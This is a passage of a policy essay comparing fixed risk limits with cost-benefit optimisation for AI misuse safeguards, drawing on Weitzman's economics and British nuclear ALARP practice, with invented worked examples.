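There may also be no clear moment at which a model becomes dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its stricter safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the relevant risk was low. More than nine months later, after work that included a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this uncertain period a "grey zone" and expects it to last a long time. A company that paused during it could not show others why they should pause too, and would probably look alarmist while its rivals recruited and raised money.

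He prefers published goals that are ambitious but achievable, and periodic reports on the current risk, whatever it is. He expects the reports to be more honest if a high estimate does not trigger a drastic penalty.

That expectation is plausible, and his account is first-hand evidence that a threshold can distort the measurements it relies on. But the pressure came from the cost of acting on a high estimate, and that cost remains under optimisation. A high estimate would still justify expensive safeguards, and people at the same company would still have to record it. Removing all consequences from the estimate would remove the pressure, but it would also remove much of the reason for making the estimate.

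A critic who replied to Karnofsky's post agreed that the security requirements were unachievable, and had told Anthropic employees so for years. By the critic's account, the employees dismissed the objection and said outsiders should hold the company to its thresholds, which makes the rewrite a broken promise. The critic also doubts the safeguards' reported success, guessing that about ten hours of work will jailbreak almost any model. If so, the safeguards would barely slow down somebody already committed to building a biological weapon.

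Karnofsky's argument applies mainly to limits that one company imposes on itself. He says the situation might be different if there were broad political support for treating AI like nuclear power. Anthropic's new framework still recommends industry-wide rules under which developers would have to make the case that their risks are low, and he would want governments to enforce them. A supporter of legally binding limits can therefore accept most of what he reports.

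### Physical chokepoints first, access limits last

An optimiser looks for the most efficient way to reduce a risk, which may not involve the AI model at all. *Thoughts on Governing Catastrophic AI Misuse Risk* (Ben_N, 2026), a forum post by a self-described outsider to the field, proposes "minimum-viable" governance of biological misuse. It starts with the physical steps of an attack, requiring DNA suppliers to screen their orders and controlling laboratory equipment and hazardous materials. Developers would also invest heavily in classifiers and monitoring, and give defenders early access to powerful models. Broad restrictions on who may use a model would come last.

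Physical controls come first because they do not depend on controlling the model. A DNA supplier that screens its orders can stop an attacker whether the advice came from a hosted model, a downloaded one or a textbook, and jailbreaking a model does not help the attacker pass the screening.

Ben_N puts access limits last because they create safety risks of their own. They can leave defenders with weaker tools and concentrate power in the few organisations that keep full access. They can also hide how far AI has advanced. If companies use their best models internally while the public sees weaker ones, everyone else gets less warning and less time to adapt, a point Ben_N credits to the forecaster Eli Lifland. A company that considers a model too dangerous to release should therefore ask whether it is safe to use in-house.

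The argument about power is the least certain of these. As Ben_N admits, letting everyone use a model may not spread power very far if only a few companies and governments can afford the computing power to run it at scale.

A 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal, by writers who have spent their careers on environmental risks and claim no expertise in AI, reaches a similar position. They recommend examining the actual pathways to catastrophe, and expect the necessary measures to be less sweeping or novel than people suppose, whether they are alarmed about AI or dismissive of the risk.

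Physical controls work only if an attack needs materials that someone can monitor and takes long enough for the authorities to intervene. A cyberattack may meet neither condition. Ben_N leaves cyberattacks aside, doubting that they could be truly catastrophic by themselves, so the proposal does not cover all the misuse a general standard would have to address.

Ben_N regards released weights as the strongest objection to continuing optimisation. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are released, so evidence of misuse could come too late, and stricter thresholds before release may be justified. This is a large concession, because it brings back limits set in advance for decisions that developers cannot reverse.

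Governments may also intervene without any agreed standard. Ben_N describes how the US government used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos models after concerns about a jailbreak. Anthropic had to restrict access for everyone because it could not reliably tell which users were US persons. No limit had been published in advance, so developers and their customers had little way to predict such a decision.

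### Prices and quantities

Economists have studied a similar choice since the 1970s. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Martin Weitzman asked whether a regulator should order a fixed amount of a good such as clean air or set a price for it and let producers decide how much to supply. A limit on residual risk resembles ordering a fixed amount. A price rule for misuse would put a figure on each expected death, say $10 million, and the developer would install every safeguard that costs less than that per expected death averted.

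If the regulator knew all the costs and benefits, it could get the same result either way. The choice matters because it has to set the rule before anyone knows exactly what safeguards will cost, and the developer finds out later. Weitzman measured the advantage of prices over quantities as

$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma^2 B''}{2C''^2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{2C''}$$

A positive $\Delta$ favours prices. The marginal cost is the cost of one more unit of safety, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the regulator's error in estimating it. $C''$ is the rate at which the marginal cost rises as the developer adds safety, and is positive. $B''$ is the rate at which the value of one more unit changes, and is negative if each unit is worth less than the one before.

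The first term, which is zero or negative, is the loss from not knowing how much safety the price will produce. The second is the gain from flexibility, since a developer facing a price buys more safety the less it turns out to cost. Their sum is positive, meaning prices are better, when marginal cost rises faster than marginal benefit falls. The formula is approximate and holds for moderate errors around the planned amount.

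Prices seem better suited to misuse. Expected harm is probability multiplied by harm, so cutting the yearly chance of an attack from 5% to 4% averts as many expected deaths as cutting it from 2% to 1%. This holds even for an attack that would kill millions, provided the safeguard changes only its probability. If every expected death counts equally, $B''$ is zero, so the first term vanishes and $\Delta$ is positive.

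For example, suppose the regulator values each death averted at $10 million. It expects averting the fortieth death to cost $10 million, and each one after that to cost $1 million more than the last. The true cost of averting each death turns out to be $5 million higher or lower than expected. Under a fixed limit the developer averts 40 deaths in both cases, while under the price it averts 35 if safeguards are expensive and 45 if they are cheap. Either way, society is $12.5 million a year better off under the price than under the limit, which matches the formula's result of 25 divided by 2.

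Supporters of a moral ceiling would reject the assumption that every expected death counts equally. If exposing people to more than a certain level of danger wrongs them, the marginal value of safety drops sharply at that level, so $B''$ is large and negative. Weitzman thought setting quantities was much better than setting prices in such cases. His example is a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights, because too few would be a disaster and extra ones would be useless.

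A more practical difficulty is that somebody has to charge the price. Weitzman's producers respond to the price because it affects their profits. An AI developer does not pay for the deaths its model contributes to unless a tax, a court or an insurer makes it pay. A company that promises to weigh those deaths against its revenue faces no such price, so the formula does not support voluntary optimisation.

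The regulator also needs something to measure. Weitzman warned that prices may be at a great disadvantage where output is hard to measure on a scale but easy to check as pass or fail. An inspector can't readily measure how much pollution seeps into the ground from an open-pit mine, but can see whether the mine has adopted the required technology. Misuse is similar, because it is much easier for an auditor to check that a classifier is running than to count the attacks it has prevented.

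A regulator might instead put a price on something measurable, such as the share of test attacks that a filter blocks. But Weitzman also pointed out that when costs and benefits tend to be high together, a producer facing a price cuts back just when its output is most valuable, so setting quantities works better. A model that is very good at biology fits this pattern, because a strict filter on it blocks more useful research and prevents more dangerous help.

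Weitzman thought that setting quantities also works better than setting prices when many parts of an organisation have to fit together. He noticed that companies almost never use internal prices to run their own departments. This fits Karnofsky's account of the jailbreak work, in which teams that would otherwise have given the problem different priorities got results because they shared a target.

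Prices have an advantage when many producers have unrelated costs, because a single price shifts the work to whoever can do it most cheaply. AI developers use similar techniques, so their costs probably rise and fall together and this advantage may be small. Countries could each face the same choice separately, since people in one can misuse a model built in another. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (2019), which Weitzman co-wrote, finds that the original rule still holds for each jurisdiction when harms cross borders, if the jurisdictions' uncertainties are independent.

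The complaint that limits go out of date is about how often regulators revise them. Weitzman pointed out that his comparison of prices and quantities would not matter if regulators could adjust either one continually and producers responded at once. *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating*, by Pizer and Prest, studies quantities that firms can trade over time. In its basic model, a government that keeps updating those quantities can reach the best possible outcome, and prices are never preferable. No such market exists for misuse risk, but the result shows that quantity limits can be flexible too.

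### When the worst cases dominate

The comparison so far assumes that expected harm is finite. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) gives a reason to doubt this for the worst catastrophes.

If outcomes follow a bell curve of known width, extreme ones are so improbable that they barely affect the average. But people have to estimate the width from limited evidence, and the true width might be much larger than their estimate. Allowing for this produces a "fat tail", in which probability falls much more slowly as outcomes become more extreme. Weitzman combined the fat tail with a common assumption in economics, that each further loss hurts more as people get closer to having nothing.

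Let $y$ be the growth in people's consumption, so that a disaster is a very negative $y$. Let $f(y)$ be its probability density and $\eta$ people's aversion to risk. The value today of having a little more consumption in the future is then proportional to

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-\eta y} f(y)\,dy.$$

As $y$ falls, the first factor grows exponentially, while a fat tail shrinks only as a power of $y$. Their product therefore grows without limit, and the integral is infinite. More evidence thins the tail, but no finite amount of it makes the integral finite. Weitzman called this the "dismal theorem". Taken literally, it means people should make almost any sacrifice now for slightly more protection against disaster.

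He avoided the infinity by assuming a minimum for consumption, which he based on something like the value of a statistical life, but for civilisation as a whole. If that value is 100 times a person's yearly consumption, the minimum is about 1% of present consumption, and if it is 1,000 times, about 0.1%. Nobody knows which figure is right, and the result of the cost-benefit analysis can depend on it.

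William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. His *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) uses a simplified version in which $\alpha$ measures aversion to low consumption and a smaller $k$ means a fatter tail. The expected loss is finite whenever $k + 2$ is greater than $\alpha$, so a fat tail alone does not make it infinite. For example, the loss is finite when $\alpha$ is 2.5 and $k$ is 1.5, but infinite when $\alpha$ is 3.5 and $k$ is 1.

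Nordhaus also thought it unrealistic to treat losing everything as infinitely bad. A society that did so would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision, but real societies tolerate tiny risks of ruin when prevention is very expensive. He added that the dismal theorem does not include a choice between policies. If no available policy can prevent the very worst outcomes, they may not affect which policy is best. He had already argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, though he accepted that extreme events sometimes matter enormously.

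*Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman, 2009) answered Nordhaus directly, and Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he cared far more about the basic ideas than about their technical form. He had anticipated part of the criticism in his original article, where he argued that cutting off the tail removes the infinity but leaves a large number that depends on where the tail is cut.

Nordhaus has the better argument about infinity, at least for misuse, because an attack cannot kill more people than exist. But Weitzman's point about the cut-off still applies. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack that kills at least 1,000 people is 1%, and that this chance falls tenfold each time the death threshold rises tenfold. Counting attacks that kill up to a million people gives about 70 expected deaths a year. Counting attacks up to the size of the world's population gives about 160. More than half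 of the larger estimate comes from attacks that kill over a million people, which are far too large for assessors to check against experience.

Weitzman worried less about biotechnology than about climate change. He reasoned that engineered crops are unlikely to overrun nature, because natural selection has already tried countless mutations. His argument is less reassuring when applied to a pathogen that someone has designed to kill.

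A developer can compare safeguards even when the distribution of harm has a fat tail. If two filters guard against the same attack, the developer can rank them by how much they reduce its probability, without estimating how bad the attack would be. It does need an estimate of the harm to decide whether either filter is worth its cost and when to stop adding more.

It is hard to put a dollar value on a catastrophe because economists usually derive the value of a statistical life from small risks, such as the extra wages people demand for slightly more dangerous work. At $10 million a life, the deaths of eight billion people would be valued at $80 quadrillion. Removing a one-in-a-million yearly chance of that would be worth $80 billion a year, and removing a one-in-100-million chance would be worth $800 million, but nobody can reliably tell those two probabilities apart. The value per life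 may also be wrong for a catastrophe this large, because it leaves out everyone who would have lived later.

Whoever sets a fixed limit faces the same choice only once, but under continuing optimisation the developer may supply new numbers for every release.

Restrictions on access to AI may have fat tails too, which gives optimisers a reply to the claim that fat tails require strict limits. Weitzman asked whether nuclear power and other proposed remedies for climate change might also have fat tails. A filter that delays vaccine research before a natural pandemic could contribute to deaths on the same scale as those from an attack. Fat tails are a reason for caution, but they do not show whether restricting a model or releasing it is more cautious.

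### Drift between competitors

A developer that optimises honestly can still contribute to a steady rise in risk if it measures marginal risk against its rivals' models. Suppose two companies take turns releasing models, and each accepts up to five more expected deaths a year than the riskiest available model would cause. If they start at 10 expected deaths a year, the figure can reach 60 after ten releases, although neither company approved an increase of more than five in any one release.

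Microsoft's safety framework uses this kind of baseline. When Microsoft assesses a model, it considers how much the model adds to the tools and information already available, including open-weight models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* objects that this makes the assessment depend on how much risk other companies tolerate.

Existing safeguards can be lost in the same way. Suppose two companies both run strict filters, leaving 10 expected deaths a year. Attackers use whichever model is easier to misuse, so if either company drops its filter, the total rises to 50. Each filter blocks some research and slows service, which together do as much harm as 15 deaths. While both filters are running, each company has good reason to keep its own, because it averts 40 deaths and does harm equal to 15. If one company drops its filter, the other's no longer averts any deaths, and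 an honest optimiser would drop it too. Together they would be better off with both filters, which avert 40 deaths and do harm equal to 30, but neither company can restore that outcome alone.

It is sometimes reasonable for a company to compare its model's risk with that of rival models. If anyone can download a model that gives the same dangerous help, a company that refuses to give it may save nobody. An optimiser can take this into account and still publish the total risk, measured against a fixed baseline, such as the 2021 tools OpenAI uses. According to Karnofsky, if Anthropic goes ahead with a high-risk model, its risk report will have to compare the company's capabilities and safeguards with those of its competitors. Disclosure makes any upward drift in risk visible, but companies still have the same reasons to go along with it.

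Fixed limits can also drift if companies set their own. In its original proposal, METR suggested that a company might continue past its own limit if it considered the risks from rivals unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways to prevent them. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its own development was no longer safe.

A regulator could stop the drift by charging every developer for the expected harm from its own model, whatever its rivals offer. A company that dropped its filter would then pay for the expected harm from the attackers it attracted. This would leave decisions with developers, as optimisers want, but the regulator would have to estimate the harm from each model accurately enough to set the charge. If it could not, it would have to cap the risk or require particular safeguards.

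## A limit with optimisation below it: the practice of nuclear and industrial safety

Regulators of dangerous industries often combine a fixed limit with optimisation. They set a level of risk that operators should not exceed, then require them to keep reducing risk below it until further safeguards would cost far more than they are worth.

In the invented example from earlier sections, the stricter filter leaves 10 expected deaths a year, under a limit of 20. Suppose closer monitoring of accounts would cut the 10 to 5. A developer that only has to meet the limit can skip the monitoring. If each death averted is worth $10 million, an optimiser would pay up to $50 million a year for it. British safety law would require more, because of ALARP's test of gross disproportion. If "gross" means three times the benefit, the developer would have to pay up to $150 million a year.

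A regulator can apply both rules without contradiction. Koessler and colleagues list ALARP and risk limits as different criteria for accepting a risk, along with using the best available technology and getting the consent of the people exposed.

### Three regions of risk

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses Britain's nuclear sites. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) divides risks into three regions. Risks in the top region are unacceptable except in exceptional circumstances. Those in the middle, where most nuclear activities fall, are tolerable if the operator has made them as low as reasonably practicable. Those at the bottom are broadly acceptable, and ONR seldom spends its own time on reducing them. "Tolerable" here means that people are willing to live with the risk for the sake of some benefit, but expect the operator to keep it under review and reduce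 it further when it can.

| Risk from accidents at a site | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| Death of any one person, on or off the site | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
| An accident that kills 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |

The boundaries come from comparisons with other risks. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, an October 2025 guide for inspectors, describes unacceptable risks as too high even for people in the most dangerous trades, such as offshore fishing and mining. It compares broadly acceptable risks to those of crossing a road or taking a train.

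The second row of the table is the closer match for catastrophic misuse. Even the stricter filter in the invented example leaves a one-in-100 chance each year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. That is a thousand times ONR's upper figure, although ONR's figure covers accidents at only one site.

The three regions are ONR policy for deciding where inspectors should look hardest, and only a few of the figures come from legal limits on radiation dose. Parliament requires operators to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable, whichever region their risk falls in. An operator whose risk is broadly acceptable therefore breaks the law if it has passed over a reasonable safeguard, while one whose risk is unacceptable can comply if there is nothing more it can reasonably do. This matters when people cite British nuclear safety as a precedent for binding limits on AI, because the law mostly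 imposes a duty to optimise rather than fixed limits.

The scheme began with nuclear power. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates most British workplaces, published it in 1992 in a document on nuclear power stations. HSE said then that regulators were applying the same philosophy to other major industrial risks, though not necessarily with the same limits, because people accept some hazards more readily than others. HSE developed the three regions further in a general framework in 2001, according to its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals.

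Spaceflight licensing also combines the two rules. The UK government's *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator in assessing ALARP* requires an applicant to show that it has taken all reasonable steps to reduce risk. The regulator must then decide separately whether the remaining risk to people outside the launch vehicle is acceptable.

The figures are widely used, but *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by four safety consultants (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues), criticises how industry handles them.

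### Gross disproportion

The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal had to decide whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of an underground road in a coal mine. According to HSE, the court held that one must weigh the risk against the measures needed to eliminate it, and that cost counts for less as the risk grows. The court compared the risk with the sacrifice "in money, time or trouble" that those measures would require. An employer has done enough only if it can show that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, and that the risk is insignificant by comparison.

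Unlike an ordinary cost-benefit test, this one puts the burden of proof on the operator rather than the regulator. The operator has to buy a safeguard, even in a close case, unless it can show that the safeguard clearly isn't worth buying.

When an operator puts numbers on the test, it may refuse a safeguard only if

$$C > d \times \Delta D \times V.$$

Here $C$ is the yearly cost of the safeguard, $\Delta D$ the expected deaths it averts each year, $V$ the value of averting one death, and $d$ the disproportion factor. When $d = 1$, this is plain cost-benefit analysis.

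No court has said what $d$ should be. The figures British regulators still quote come from evidence that John Locke, a former head of HSE, gave to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. According to ONR, he suggested a factor of up to three for risks to workers and, for risks to the public, about two when the risk is low and around ten when it is high. ONR has no formula of its own and judges each case separately. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a note for inspectors of major industrial hazards, says that the disproportion must always be gross but does not define "gross".

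The *ALARP Demonstration Guidance Document* from Ireland's energy regulator, CER, makes the calculation more explicit. An operator works out a safeguard's cost per death averted and compares it with a preset value multiplied by a disproportion factor. This is the price rule that economists compare with quantity limits, with a multiplier that favours safety.

Requiring an operator to spend up to three times the benefit of a safeguard has the same effect as telling it to count every expected death as three. ALARP is therefore still an optimisation, weighted towards safety by a known factor. If the risk estimate is too low by more than that factor, the operator will still provide too little protection.

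In practice, few operators settle the matter with a calculation. ONR reduces the test to two questions: what more could the operator do, and why shouldn't it do it? Where experience has shown which measures make a risk as low as reasonably practicable, inspectors treat those measures as "relevant good practice" and expect to find them. An operator may use cost-benefit analysis to support its argument, but not as the whole argument. It can't use the analysis to justify poor engineering or an intolerable risk, or to reject good practice unless the alternative is at least as good.

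Good practice also changes, which partly answers the complaint that safety rules go out of date. An operator reviewing an old plant must compare it with the standards for a new one and close the gaps unless doing so would be grossly disproportionate. An AI developer under a similar duty would have to consider adding its newest classifiers to older models that customers can still use.

### Whose costs and which benefits

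ALARP compares the cost of a safeguard with the risk it removes. The test does not cover whether the activity as a whole is beneficial enough to justify its risk. Operators sometimes argue that their plant serves national security or maintains the electricity supply, and ONR replies that it has neither the legal authority nor the knowledge to judge such claims. An AI developer under the same rule could not defend a weak filter by citing a race with China or its model's contribution to science.

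Ability to pay is irrelevant too, so a small company has to meet the same standard as a large one, even if the safeguard would ruin it. Lost profit, however, does count as a cost. If a power station must shut down while engineers install new equipment, the operator may include the income it loses, but only for the extra days of shutdown that the equipment requires.

British practice fits AI misuse poorly when the burden of a safety measure falls on outsiders. ONR tells inspectors not to count sacrifices outside the operator's own undertaking, so one nuclear site cannot count burdens on a neighbouring site. If this rule were applied literally to a misuse filter, the developer could count the subscription it loses when a virologist gives up on the model, but not the vaccine she fails to develop. The rule could therefore require filters that do more harm than good.

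ONR has a partial remedy. After deciding whether an operator has met its duty, it considers wider effects before choosing how to act, such as the public interest and any increase in risk elsewhere. It might decide, for example, that delaying work at one site would create a greater danger at another. An AI regulator could count blocked research among these wider effects, leaving the developer's duty intact but declining to enforce it where enforcement would do net harm. The regulator would then make the hardest judgement, and it has less reason than the developer to exaggerate the benefits of a permissive filter.

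### When a site is above the line

ONR's upper figures, other than legal dose limits, are softer than strict fixed limits. An operator that exceeds a legal dose limit must get back under it. If a site exceeds one of the other figures, ONR considers shutting it down but may let it continue if nothing reasonably practicable would reduce the risk in the short term. ONR then wants a plan to reduce the risk as soon as possible, and it raises the degree of disproportion the operator must show before refusing a safeguard.

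The exception exists because closing a facility does not always remove the danger. ONR judges that several facilities left over from Britain's early civil and military nuclear programmes pose unacceptable risks, or soon will if their operators do nothing. Some hold old waste in conditions unsuitable for the long term. Retrieving that waste raises the risk temporarily before lowering it permanently, so a rule that forbade any operation above the limit would forbid the clean-up.

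The limit can therefore be exceeded when nothing safer is available, but not for profit. New facilities get less leeway because their builders still have alternatives. ONR expects them to be below the upper figure at a minimum, and expects modern practice to bring them below the lower one.

Most decisions about AI concern new models, and a developer can always withdraw a hosted model or decline to launch it, so it would seldom have a good claim to the exception. Released weights are more like the old waste store. Once they are public, a regulator can only look for ways to reduce the danger, such as stricter screening of DNA orders. Both cases support applying the limit most firmly before release.

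### Radiation doses: a cap with a price underneath

Radiation protection applies the same structure to radiation dose, which instruments can measure. Its principles come from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent expert body. An activity that exposes people to radiation must do more good than harm (justification), nobody's dose may exceed a set limit (limitation), and the operator must keep doses as low as reasonably achievable even below the limit (optimisation). The last principle is usually called ALARA, and ONR treats it as equivalent to ALARP.

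In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) limits most workers to 5 rem a year. A rem is a unit of radiation dose that accounts for the biological effect of different kinds of radiation. When the NRC last overhauled its rules, in 1991, it chose the limit so that a worker's risk of dying from a radiation-induced cancer would roughly match the risk of death in other industries. The ICRP was then moving to a stricter recommendation, an average of 2 rem a year over five years, but the NRC kept its limit at 5 rem.

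Below the limit, a price can tell an operator when to stop. The NRC publishes a value for each unit of dose avoided, and a plant can use it to decide whether extra shielding is worthwhile. To see how such a price works, suppose that one rem gives a person a one-in-2,000 chance of a fatal cancer and that averting a death is worth $10 million. Avoiding one rem is then worth $5,000. A shield that spares 20 workers half a rem a year avoids 10 rem in total, so it is worth up to $50,000 a year. (These figures are invented for the illustration.)

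The calculation assumes that harm is proportional to dose all the way down to zero (the linear no-threshold model). Nobody can confirm this directly at low doses, because about 20% of Americans will die of solid cancers in any case, and a few additional cancers can't be detected among them. According to the ICRP, the statistical evidence becomes hard to interpret below a dose of about 100 milligray, which for gamma rays is twice the American yearly limit for workers. Radiation regulators thus know the dose well but the resulting harm much less well. They can still optimise, because they can reduce the measured dose and put a price on it.

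### The American move to drop ALARA

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both ALARA and the linear no-threshold model (Executive Order 14300). According to the law firm Pillsbury, the order also required the agency to consider "determinate radiation limits". Fortune (2026) links the order to the president's plan to quadruple nuclear power production, as data centres and AI push up demand for electricity.

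The Energy Department acted first and removed ALARA from its own regulations. These cover its reactors and some that contractors run, including those in a pilot programme for new designs. The American Institute of Physics reported that members of Congress and nuclear experts were divided over the change.

The NRC (2026) announced its own proposal on 1 July 2026 and published it two weeks later. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, calls it potentially the most significant revision of the agency's radiation standards since 1991. The proposal would delete the ALARA requirements, keep the dose limits and add a "graded approach", under which operators take more rigorous precautions as doses approach a limit. In effect, several preset thresholds would replace the open-ended duty to optimise. The change was still pending on 27 August, four days before the deadline for public comments (Brumfiel,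 *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, 2026). Speakers at a meeting that AIP covered expected the final rules in November. A different rule under the same order, on licence disputes, did become final that month (National Law Review, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026).

The NRC complains that ALARA does not make clear when an operator has done enough, that operators have often gone on reducing very small doses "without a reasonable stopping point", and that the duty is so subjective that inspectors can enforce it selectively. The amount operators will pay to avoid a given dose varies widely and is generally far above the NRC's published value. Five years earlier, in 2021, the agency had defended ALARA against petitions to abolish it, saying it required reasonable measures rather than the lowest possible dose. The NRC still considers that description correct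 and blames the way people have applied the rule.

This is a real weakness of optimisation, though critics of optimisation in AI mostly fear the opposite, that companies will do too little. American nuclear operators had a duty to optimise, inspectors to satisfy and a limit above them, and they apparently did more than the NRC's published price justified. But that price already gave them a stopping point, and the agency could have tried making it binding before giving up on optimisation.

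The reform is also in tension with the linear no-threshold model, which the NRC's proposal continues to use, as AIP notes. On that model, every reduction in dose below the limit still prevents some cancers. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* makes this its main objection. The NRC would have to answer that the remaining benefits are too small or too uncertain to justify the effort.

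The agency expects the proposal to save industry about $9.5 million a year, and state and federal regulators nearly $1 million. If each death is valued at $10 million, roughly one additional fatal cancer a year would cancel these savings. That is a small margin for a change that covers every NRC licensee, though the agency also hopes for benefits it could not quantify.

The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying that the dose limits "remain unchanged" and that only "unnecessary ambiguity" will be removed. Operators could also keep their existing programmes. The proposal would keep the same figures but make the limits more permissive, by letting workers exceed certain annual limits if they stay within a multi-year total and by allowing case-by-case variances from the limits for the public.

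For AI policy, the episode suggests that an unpriced duty to do what is reasonable is vulnerable when a government is in a hurry. The limits held up better under the same political pressure, perhaps because they were specific. But this is only one case, and the executive order had asked for fixed limits.

### A worked example

The rules can recommend different safeguards even when everyone accepts the same estimates. Suppose an AI-assisted attack would cost society $100 billion. The developer can run the model with no safeguards or with one of three packages, A, B or C. All the figures are invented, and costs and losses are in millions of dollars a year.

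| Safeguards | Yearly chance of the attack | Expected loss | Cost of safeguards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| A | 2 in 10,000 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| B | 5 in 100,000 | 5 | 40 | 45 |
| C | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 240 | 241 |

An optimiser who minimises the total picks A, because moving from A to B would cost another $30 million and avert only $15 million of expected loss.

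Under ALARP with a disproportion factor of 3, the developer must move from A to B, because that step costs only twice what it saves. The developer may refuse the step from B to C, which costs $200 million and saves $4 million, a ratio of 50.

Only C meets a limit of one in 100,000 a year, the same as ONR's upper figure for accidents that kill at least 100 people.

The ALARP result depends on comparing each package with the next one. C would seem to pass the test if compared with no safeguards, since it costs $240 million and averts $99 million of harm, a ratio of about 2.4, but B provides nearly all of that benefit at a sixth of the price. ONR wants operators to start with the safest option and justify choosing anything less safe. This leads to the same comparison, because the developer would have to justify giving up C to save $200 million.

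Here the packages and their costs stay the same, but every probability is wrong by the same factor. The last column adds a combined rule, which applies ALARP below a looser limit of one in 10,000. Under a limit alone, the developer chooses the cheapest package that meets it.

| True probabilities | Lowest total cost | ALARP, factor 3 | Limit of 1 in 100,000 | Limit of 1 in 10,000 with ALARP below |
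|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times lower | None | A | B | A |
| As estimated | A | B | C | B |
| Ten times higher | B | B | Nothing passes | C |
| A hundred times higher | C | C | Nothing passes | Nothing passes |

Every rule, including the combined one, gives a different answer when the estimate changes, so all of them need a good estimate. The combined rule's limit makes a difference when the probabilities are ten times higher. Under ALARP alone, the developer would stop at B, because C costs $200 million more and averts only $40 million of loss. Under the limit, the developer must choose C anyway. Somebody who accepts the limit for moral reasons will think this correct, while a strict optimiser will think it wastes $160 million.

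The two rules differ in how visible their mistakes are. Suppose the developer relies on the original estimates and the true risk is ten times higher. An optimising developer runs A, believing that the total cost to society is $30 million a year. The actual cost is $210 million, and B would have reduced it to $90 million. Even at the true risk, the chance of an attack in any one year is only one in 500, so the developer could easily go decades without discovering its mistake. If someone does correct the estimate, the developer switches from A to B, and outsiders may never hear about it.

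Under the limit, the same developer runs C and reports that it complies, although the true risk is ten times what the limit allows. At first, this error is as hard to see as it is under optimisation. But when someone corrects the estimate, no available package meets the limit and the developer has to take the model off the market. Customers, competitors and journalists will want to know why. Under optimisation, the same error leads only to a somewhat worse choice of safeguards, which is easier to miss. Because errors are more visible under a limit, outsiders have more reason to scrutinise the estimate, but the developer also has a strong reason to resist correcting it.

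The cost of a mistaken estimate also depends on whether it is too high or too low. If the true risk is a tenth of the estimate, the optimiser has wasted only $2 million a year by choosing A over nothing. The developer under the limit has spent $240 million on C when B would have complied for $40 million, and the developer following ALARP has overspent by about $30 million. But if the true risk is ten times the estimate, the developer following ALARP has already chosen the cheapest package overall, while the optimiser is losing $120 million a year. A disproportion factor works like insurance against underestimating the risk, but a factor of 3 does not cover every error. If the true risk is a hundred times the estimate, the original choice of B under ALARP costs $200 million a year more than C would have.

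Nuclear operators normally use deliberately cautious assumptions, but ONR warns that these can backfire when the purpose is to choose safeguards. In a severe accident, an overly cautious analysis may suggest that nothing further would help. Similarly, an AI developer that assumes attackers will beat any filter will conclude that a better filter is worthless. Realistic estimates avoid this problem but can miss a "cliff edge", where a small change in an assumption makes the consequences much worse. ONR expects operators to test how much their results depend on each assumption, and to support a safety claim with several independent arguments so that the claim does not depend on a single number.

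### What does not carry over to misuse

ONR does not apply its three regions to deliberate attacks on nuclear sites. It reasons that security threats come from an "intelligent adversary" whose planned actions do not lend themselves to numerical estimates as accidents often do. It instead judges security risks qualitatively, using the government's threat assessment, how attractive and vulnerable each target is, what material the site holds and how much harm an attack could do. The most serious objection to borrowing the whole scheme seems to be that ONR, which supplies the best-known model for combining limits with optimisation, does not use it for the kind of problem that AI misuse presents.

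The worked example assumes that package B keeps the yearly chance of an attack at five in 100,000. Because attackers adapt, that chance could rise even if the safeguard stayed the same, possibly before the developer noticed.

Feakins and colleagues find a similar divide in the documents engineers write to justify their systems. Safety cases, which cover accidents, and security cases, which cover attacks, have developed as largely separate fields despite attempts to merge them. Proposals to use safety cases for AI misuse sometimes overlook this history.

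AI developers also lack data on failures. Nuclear engineers, like those who certify aircraft, can work from the failure rates of parts, but AI developers have no comparable record of attacks that got past their safeguards. Even with their data, nuclear engineers are very uncertain about the worst accidents, which hardly ever happen.

Misuse also has no equivalent of a dose. Radiation workers can wear badges that record their exposure, and a manager can total the readings to see whether last year's shielding worked. An AI developer can count blocked requests or time how long testers take to break a filter, but these measure the safeguard rather than the harm it prevents. No accepted figure converts an extra hour of resistance into expected deaths, so a regulator cannot set a price per hour as the NRC sets one per unit of dose. A misuse regulator would have to extrapolate at nearly every step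 from a test result to an attack, whereas radiation regulators extrapolate once, from high doses to low ones.

The British scheme also relies on a strong regulator. An operator needs a licence with 36 conditions, and breaching any of them is a crime punishable by an unlimited fine or prison. ONR can refuse permission to start or continue an activity, and it decides whether a safeguard is reasonably practicable, though the courts can overrule it. If an AI company adopted ALARP voluntarily, it would estimate the risk, choose the disproportion factor and judge whether its own refusal to spend more was justified. An internal committee might make that judgement, as radiation committees do at many American plants, but the company would have appointed the committee.

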